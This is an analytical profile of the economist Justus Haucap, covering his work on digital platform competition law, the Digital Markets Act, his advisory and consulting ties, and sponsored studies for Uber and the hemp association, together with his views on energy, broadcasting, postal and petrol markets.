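High concentration does not prove that a platform can keep its position, and Haucap and Heimeshoff treated concentration and lasting market power as separate questions in *Google, Facebook, Amazon, eBay* (2013). They examined whether the leading companies in search, online auctions and social networks had lasting market power, and whether the answer justified special regulation on top of general competition law.

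The three markets differ in how easily users can switch platforms. Trying another search engine takes a few seconds. A seller who leaves an auction site loses their good ratings, and someone who leaves a social network loses touch with friends unless those friends move too. A rule that suits one of these markets may therefore be pointless in another.

Haucap also assessed companies individually when he wrote for a wider audience. He lists a 2012 article whose title translates as "How long will Google's monopoly last?" The title implies that Google had a monopoly but leaves open whether it would be permanent. Haucap (2014) published *Amazon ist kein Monopolist* ("Amazon is not a monopolist") when German booksellers and publishers were complaining about Amazon's terms.

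The same summer, in *Stellen Google, Amazon, Facebook & Co. wirklich die marktwirtschaftliche Ordnung zur Disposition?*, Haucap and Kehder (2014) asked whether the internet companies were really putting the market economy at risk. Their article also appeared in a debate in the journal ifo Schnelldienst. According to its summary, *Market dominance of Google, Amazon, etc* (2014), they saw some market power at Google, which came from the amount of data it analysed and its ability to combine data from different services. They were cautious even about Google's share of roughly 90 per cent of searches, because people also look for hotels on booking sites and for products on Amazon. They thought the concessions Google had offered the European Commission that year pointed in the right direction.

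In 2014 Haucap apparently still expected the existing law, applied case by case, to deal with Google. Within a few years he was helping to rewrite it. He consistently judged Google and Amazon differently because the companies differ, but he changed his mind about how early the law should intervene.

### The 2018 study and the tenth amendment

The federal economics ministry commissioned a study on abuse of dominance from Haucap, the law professor Heike Schweitzer, the economist Wolfgang Kerber and Robert Welker. They completed the study, *Modernisierung der Missbrauchsaufsicht für marktmächtige Unternehmen*, in August 2018.

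Their most original proposal was to forbid a platform with superior market power from obstructing multi-homing or switching where this was likely to make the market tip, even if the platform was not yet dominant. They wanted this because the rules on abuse mostly apply to companies that are already dominant, and tipping is very hard to reverse. In the example above, the authority could stop A from banning its sellers from B while B still had enough of them to compete.

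They also wanted to extend the protection of dependent companies. German law forbids a company from unfairly treating firms that have no reasonable alternative to dealing with it, but at the time this mainly protected small and medium-sized firms. The four proposed dropping the size limit because a large manufacturer can depend on a platform too. They wanted the law to recognise that a company may depend on access to another's data, and that a platform can have power simply because it is the intermediary between two groups. For mergers, they suggested a way to stop a dominant company from systematically buying young, fast-growing firms that might compete with it later.

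Parliament adopted much of this in the tenth amendment to the German Competition Act, which came into force in January 2021. The amendment banned obstructing competitors' efforts to build network effects of their own, extended the protection of dependent companies to large ones, and included provisions on data and the power of intermediaries. It left out the proposed test for the serial purchase of start-ups. Because the ministry ordered the study before drafting the bill, the study is much more closely linked to the tenth amendment than the Monopolies Commission's report was to the eighth.

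Section 19a, the best-known part of the amendment, lets the Federal Cartel Office designate a company as having paramount significance for competition across markets and then forbid it certain conduct, such as favouring its own services. The four had not proposed such a power. Haucap lists a 2021 article with Schweitzer on how German and European law limit the power of the large platforms.

A serious objection to acting early against tipping is that users may be better off on one large platform than on two half-empty ones, so an authority that intervenes before any platform is dominant may protect the worse service. The proposal partly meets this objection because it leaves users free to gather on one platform and restricts only what a platform may do to keep them from going elsewhere. However, someone must still predict which contract terms are likely to tip a market, which is difficult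 because a discount for loyal sellers can be a way to shut out a rival or just a lower price.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Commission took a different approach in the Digital Markets Act, which it proposed in December 2020. The act sets duties in advance for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, so the Commission does not first have to prove dominance and abuse in each case. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop businesses from offering lower prices elsewhere, which makes multi-homing more attractive to them.

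In 2021 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published *The EU Digital Markets Act*, an assessment of the proposal by a panel of six economists. Haucap served on the panel with Luís Cabral, Geoffrey Parker, Georgios Petropoulos, Marshall Van Alstyne and Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission. One idea in their report was "in situ" access to data, which would let users allow a competitor's software to work with their data where it is stored, instead of copying it to the competitor. The panel was assessing an existing draft, so its members were not responsible for the basic design.

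Any such law needs a way to decide which companies are gatekeepers. The final act presumes that a company is one if it has either an annual EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros or a market value of at least 75 billion euros, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Haucap's page on EconPapers, an online index of economics papers, lists a 2021 paper he co-wrote on an alternative, *Total consumer time: A new approach to identifying digital gatekeepers*.

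Measuring time is attractive because many platforms charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. A count of monthly users gives the same weight to someone who opens an app once and someone who spends 40 hours on it. But time can understate a platform's importance. People leave a good search engine quickly, and a marketplace can be indispensable to sellers even if buyers spend only a few minutes there. The act as adopted uses turnover, market value and user numbers rather than hours.

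EconPapers also lists a contribution by Haucap from the same year on the possible welfare effects of companies using algorithms, *Mögliche Wohlfahrtswirkungen eines Einsatzes von Algorithmen*. Pricing algorithms are difficult for competition law to deal with. They can react to a shortage within minutes, which helps buyers find what is available. But if several rivals use them, prices may stay high without any agreement between the companies, and the ban on cartels applies only where there is some form of coordination.

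## Whom has he advised, who has paid for his studies, and what does he argue in public?

Haucap's best-known work on digital competition law was for public bodies, but he has also advised companies and business associations. A private company paid for his most disputed study. He lists his advisory posts, with dates, in his CV.

### Agencies, think tanks and companies

Since 2015 he has belonged to the academic working group of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications, post, energy networks and railways. He became the group's deputy chairman in 2016. The group advises the agency but makes no decisions itself. In 2014 and 2015 he was also an expert member of a Berlin state parliament commission on the city's energy supply.

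His longest-standing think-tank ties are to groups that favour markets. He has been president of Econwatch, a society for policy analysis, since 2008. He joined the Kronberger Kreis, the academic advisory council of Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, in 2012 and the board of trustees of Prometheus, a classical liberal institute, in 2015. From 2017 to 2023 he sat on the scientific council of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank with a wider range of views.

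Haucap's main commercial role is at Düsseldorf Competition Economics, a consultancy in which he has been a partner since 2013. Its former name, DICE Consult, was easy to confuse with that of the university institute. Such firms write economic reports for companies and authorities, for instance on a planned merger or the damage done by a cartel. Haucap was still an ordinary member of the Monopolies Commission when he became a partner. The ban on members representing business associations or trade unions did not cover consulting or posts at individual companies, and business executives have regularly served on the Commission.

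Haucap has sat on the group advisory board of the energy company RWE since 2014. Such a board advises the management but, unlike a supervisory board, does not appoint or control it. In 2014 he also joined the advisory board of rhenag, a regional energy supplier, and began a four-year term as chairman of a council that advised RWE, and later its subsidiary Innogy, on corporate responsibility. He also advises several associations, including those of the cannabis industry (since 2020) and of Deutsche Post's competitors in the letter market (since 2022).

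Some of these positions overlap with his public ones, since the Federal Network Agency regulates both energy networks and postal services. He was criticising subsidies for renewable energy by 2009 and signing critical reports on Deutsche Post as chairman of the Monopolies Commission, years before he took the positions in those industries, so the overlap does not show that a client has changed his opinions. Readers of his work on energy or postal services still need to know about these positions.

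### The economy minister's advisers

In 2025 the Christian Democrat economy minister Katherina Reiche appointed Haucap to a new circle of four advisers. He says he joined in August. The University of Technology Nuremberg (2025) announced the circle on 4 September and named the other members as Stefan Kolev of Zwickau, Volker Wieland of Frankfurt and Veronika Grimm, an energy economist and professor at the university. The circle is separate from the ministry's much older and larger scientific advisory board.

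The four advisers are unpaid. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Justus Haucap becomes advisor to minister Katherina Reiche*, they cover energy, competition, finance and general questions of regulation, and Haucap did not move to the ministry. The IMFS, Wieland's institute for monetary and financial stability in Frankfurt, quoted Reiche as wanting the four to be "critical companions".

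They finished their first report, on how to revive economic growth, by 27 September. According to IMFS's *A Growth Agenda for Germany* (2025), the report recommended that the government allow innovation and structural change, choose public investments more strategically, deregulate more systematically, support deeper European integration, and reform taxes and social security. Grimm, Haucap and colleagues (2026) republished the report as a working paper, *Eine Wachstumsagenda für Deutschland*.

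Allowing structural change mostly means not propping up declining firms, so that workers and capital can move to growing ones. The usual objection is that they often don't move, and a region that loses its main employer may stay poor for decades. A country may also lose an industry that it later needs in a crisis.

Critics objected to both the membership and the advice. *Wirtschaftsministerin Reiche baut einen neoliberalen Beirat*, an article in the left-wing economics magazine Surplus, called the circle neoliberal and alleged conflicts of interest. An unpaid adviser can still have a conflict through other work. Haucap's most obvious potential conflict is in energy, on which he advises both the minister and RWE. However, none of the report's five main recommendations is specific to energy.

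The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2025), a data protection association, attacked the report's comments on EU digital rules. It argued that the alternatives to the European approach are those of China and the United States, which also regulate but do so in an authoritarian way.

The four advisers have similar views. The Dutch Duitsland Instituut described Grimm, Wieland and Haucap as following a classical liberal course and contrasted them with Jens Südekum, an adviser to the Social Democrat finance minister and co-author of a plan for 500 billion euros of infrastructure spending. Haucap and Wieland both belong to the Kronberger Kreis. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025) had both speak at its annual conference that year, Haucap on a panel about getting more growth without a bigger state. Reiche's advisers are therefore unlikely to give her a strong case for more public spending, although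 the government also hears from economists such as Südekum.

### The study for Uber

In early 2015 the American company Uber was fighting Germany's taxi firms in court. Its uberPOP service let private drivers carry paying passengers in their own cars. On 24 February Haucap presented a study on such services at the DIW, a research institute in Berlin. The slides, *Mehr Mobilitätsanbieter in Deutschland* (Haucap, Pavel and colleagues, 2015), described Germany's taxi rules as largely a product of the time before digitalisation. The title slide lists Haucap's affiliation as DICE, the university institute. According to *Opportunities of digitisation in markets for urban mobility*, a notice from the DIW's consulting arm, DIW Econ, Uber commissioned the study, which DIW Econ produced jointly with DICE Consult.

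In August, Haucap, Pavel and colleagues (2015) published the full calculation in *Chancen der Digitalisierung auf Märkten für urbane Mobilität*. They based it on an average Hamburg taxi ride of 6.43 kilometres and about 14 minutes. Such a ride cost an average of 16.38 euros by taxi in the five German cities where Uber was active, compared with 11.03 euros by uberPOP in Frankfurt and 7.98 euros in Munich.

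The researchers then checked whether drivers could cover their costs at these fares. They added up fuel, wear, the car's loss in value, Uber's commission and an income of 8.50 euros an hour, the minimum wage at the time. The result depended heavily on how much of their working time drivers spent with a passenger. Hamburg taxis carried passengers 28 per cent of the time, and at that rate the uberPOP ride would have to cost 13.80 euros. It would have to cost only 9.82 euros at 47.8 per cent, the average the researchers calculated from Uber's own data for Chicago, Amsterdam, Stockholm and Paris in December 2014.

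To estimate the benefit to passengers, they applied the Frankfurt fare to all five cities and assumed that new services would win 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the market. The largest estimate, 48.7 million euros a year, was for Berlin, with a market share of 20 per cent and a 5 per cent cut in ordinary taxi fares in response. Of this, passengers who switched would save 30.6 million euros and those who stayed with taxis 18.1 million.

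Haucap and colleagues assumed both the market share and the cut in taxi fares. With a share of 5 per cent, the Berlin total is 29.1 million euros, of which 21.5 million comes from the fare cut. The taxi association was then demanding an average fare increase of about 25 per cent because of the new minimum wage. Haucap and colleagues replied that lower fares could fill idle taxis and so raise drivers' earnings, but conceded that this required a strong response from passengers, which nobody had measured for these cities.

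They also argued that the savings came mainly from busier drivers rather than from avoiding the rules. Their numbers only partly support this. Even with as much idle time as a Hamburg taxi, the uberPOP ride was 2.58 euros cheaper than the average taxi, almost half the gap between the taxi fare and Uber's Frankfurt fare. One reason is that the calculation left out the fixed costs of owning a car, since an occasional driver would have to pay them anyway. It also assumed that drivers earned too little from rides to have to charge VAT.

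On the other hand, the researchers underestimated the benefit by ignoring the additional rides people would take at lower fares. They could also have used the much cheaper Munich fare. No one could check the forecast, because a Frankfurt court banned uberPOP throughout Germany in March 2015.

### The fee, and what it shows

The study drew attention again in July 2022 with the Uber Files, a leak to the Guardian of tens of thousands of emails, invoices and other internal documents. heise online's *Uber Files* described how journalists from several countries used the documents to report on Uber's lobbying of politicians, including Emmanuel Macron. The Guardian also reported on Uber's payments to academics. According to the leaked documents, the fee for the German study was 48,000 euros plus VAT, and Haucap launched it at events in Berlin for politicians and other influential people. Six people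 from three organisations worked on the study, so the fee does not show how much he himself earned.

In a footnote on the first page of the August version, the authors disclosed that they had based it on a report they wrote for Uber, but they did not give the fee. Economists disagree about whether the amount matters. Axios' *$100K got Uber research published in prestigious outlet* (2022) is about a study for which Uber had paid the American economist Alan Krueger. In it, a prominent colleague called a payment of that size "not trivial" and relevant.

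The paper appeared in 2017 in the *List Forum*, when Haucap was its lead editor. Editors do publish in their own journals, and he and his co-authors had already thanked the journal's anonymous referees in 2015. Still, review at his own journal was a weaker check than review at an outside one would have been. The World Economics Association's *How UBER Money Dominates and Distorts Economic Research on Ride–Hailing Platforms* included the study among its examples but wrongly described Haucap's co-authors as coming from Uber. Three of them worked for DIW Econ and two for DICE Consult.

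The fee is poor evidence that Haucap changed his mind for money. The Monopolies Commission, which he belonged to until June 2014, had argued that year that new providers could bring more competition to the taxi market. He still held this view in February 2021 at a Bundestag hearing on a reform of the passenger transport law. There he criticised the rule that hire cars must return to base after a ride for making their trips artificially expensive, and he called for more flexible fares.

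There are good arguments on the other side. Taxis must accept passengers within their area, keep operating when business is slow and charge the official fare. If hire cars can wait in the same streets without these duties, they can take the profitable trips and leave the rest to taxis. Haucap and colleagues thought that driver ratings and flexible prices would solve many of the problems the rules were meant to prevent. That is more convincing for service quality than for whether a passenger can get a ride for a short trip from a remote suburb at night.

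A sponsor can influence research without changing anyone's opinion. Uber could choose economists who already favoured opening the market, and it chose consumer benefits as the subject. The headline figure therefore includes passengers' gains from lower fares but not taxi drivers' losses. Uber also supplied the data on how busy its drivers were. ProMarket (2022) criticised the company for attracting academics with exclusive access to its data and attacking studies that contradicted it. Yet economists often cannot get such data elsewhere, and in 2022 Haucap published an article on the lack of data as a problem for economic policy advice in Germany.

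Readers can check the study's arithmetic and replace the assumed market share or fare cut with other figures. The study makes a reasonable case that passengers would have gained something. The 48 million euros is an upper estimate for one city and depends on favourable assumptions, so politicians should not have treated it as a forecast.

### Cannabis and the public budget

The German Hemp Association, which campaigns for legal cannabis, also sponsored a study by Haucap and Leon Knoke. In 2021, they estimated that legalisation would improve public finances by about 4.7 billion euros a year. Most of this would come from new revenue, above all from a special cannabis tax, and the rest from savings on police and courts.

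The main assumption was that licensed shops would sell about 400 tonnes a year. This requires most users to give up their dealers, but a high tax, which raises more revenue per gram, makes illegal cannabis more attractive. Reducing cannabis policing also does not automatically save the treasury money, since officers who stop pursuing users will usually do other work. The law that Germany adopted in 2024 allows home growing and non-profit clubs but not general sale in shops, so the government could not collect most of the expected tax revenue.

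### Energy subsidies

Haucap has written a regular column on money and everyday life for the newspaper Rheinische Post since 2022. He also has two podcasts. In *Bei Anruf Wettbewerb*, which began in 2021, he discusses competition cases with Rupprecht Podszun, a law professor in Düsseldorf. In *Feld & Haucap*, he discusses economic policy in general with the Freiburg economist Lars Feld, a fellow member of the Kronberger Kreis. The second podcast began in 2021 according to Haucap's CV, but in 2022 according to a short biography by DICE.

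Energy is one of Haucap's oldest subjects. Germany long guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for 20 years, with higher prices for more expensive technologies. In 2013 Haucap and the lawyer Jürgen Kühling called for a quota instead. Electricity suppliers would have to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources and prove it with tradable certificates. Suppose wind power costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and solar power 15. With fixed prices, producers of both are paid their higher or lower rate, while under a quota suppliers would buy wind power first and save 6 cents on each kilowatt-hour that replaces solar power.

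The best objection is that an expensive technology may become cheap, but only if someone buys it early. German subsidies helped create a mass market for solar panels, whose price then fell by more than 80 per cent in about a decade. A quota also leaves investors uncertain about what their certificates will be worth, so they pay more for loans. Germany did not adopt a quota. Since 2017 it has set the subsidy for most large plants by auction, which introduces price competition but still gives the winners some security. The fall in solar prices supports Haucap's opponents, although it does not prove that Germany had to pay as much as it did.

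### Broadcasting, post and petrol

Haucap wrote a Kronberger Kreis study with five co-authors that called for fundamental reform of public broadcasting, which households finance through a compulsory fee of about 18 euros a month. The economic case for reform starts from a change in technology. Frequencies used to be scarce and broadcasters could not charge individual viewers, but neither limit applies to streaming. On this reasoning, a fee is easiest to justify for programmes that people value as citizens but that commercial companies would not make, such as reporting on regional politics.

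In 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same changes. It held that public broadcasting becomes more important when online platforms select content to hold people's attention and false reports spread easily. A broadcaster that makes only what the market leaves out may also lose the large audience it needs to inform the public. Economics can help identify which programmes the market would provide anyway, but not how much a democracy should pay for a common source of news.

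In 2021, Haucap co-wrote an article about a new legal presumption against margin squeezes in the postal market. Deutsche Post sells delivery to rivals that collect and sort letters themselves, and it also competes with them for large customers. Suppose it charges a rival 60 cents for delivery but charges large customers 65 cents for the whole service. A rival that can collect and sort for 8 cents loses 3 cents on each letter, even if Deutsche Post needs 10 cents to do the same. Competition on the merits cannot explain such prices. Deutsche Post's defenders point out that it has to serve the whole country while its rivals can concentrate on profitable business mail, and that the number of letters is falling. These points may justify paying openly for rural delivery, but they hardly justify a margin squeeze.

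In 2017 Haucap and four colleagues examined how petrol sellers and buyers had changed their behaviour under a price-reporting rule. Since 2013 filling stations have had to report every price change to the Federal Cartel Office, which passes the data on to price comparison apps. A station that charges more than its neighbours can lose drivers who compare prices. But stations can see the same data, and a station has little reason to cut its price if it knows its rivals will match the cut within minutes. The rule therefore helps only if enough drivers use the apps.

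### What competition policy is for

Haucap wrote a retrospective for the 2026 volume of the yearbook *ORDO* on an old German dispute over the aim of competition policy. The article has the same title as a 1967 essay by the economist Erich Hoppmann, "Competition as the norm of competition policy". Hoppmann believed the state should protect the freedom to compete rather than aim for particular results, because nobody can know in advance what competition will produce. Erhard Kantzenbach, who later chaired the Monopolies Commission, instead wanted policy to promote the market structures most likely to yield efficiency and innovation.

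There is a similar disagreement in competition law today over whether to judge cases individually or by fixed rules. If authorities judge each case by its effects on prices and quality, they can allow a useful exclusive contract. But they need a lot of data, and companies cannot easily tell beforehand what is legal. Fixed rules are quicker and more predictable, but they ban some harmless conduct.

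Haucap's work draws on both traditions. His study of drug mergers measured their effects, while the 2018 proposal on tipping would protect rivals' chance to compete even before anyone could measure the harm to consumers.
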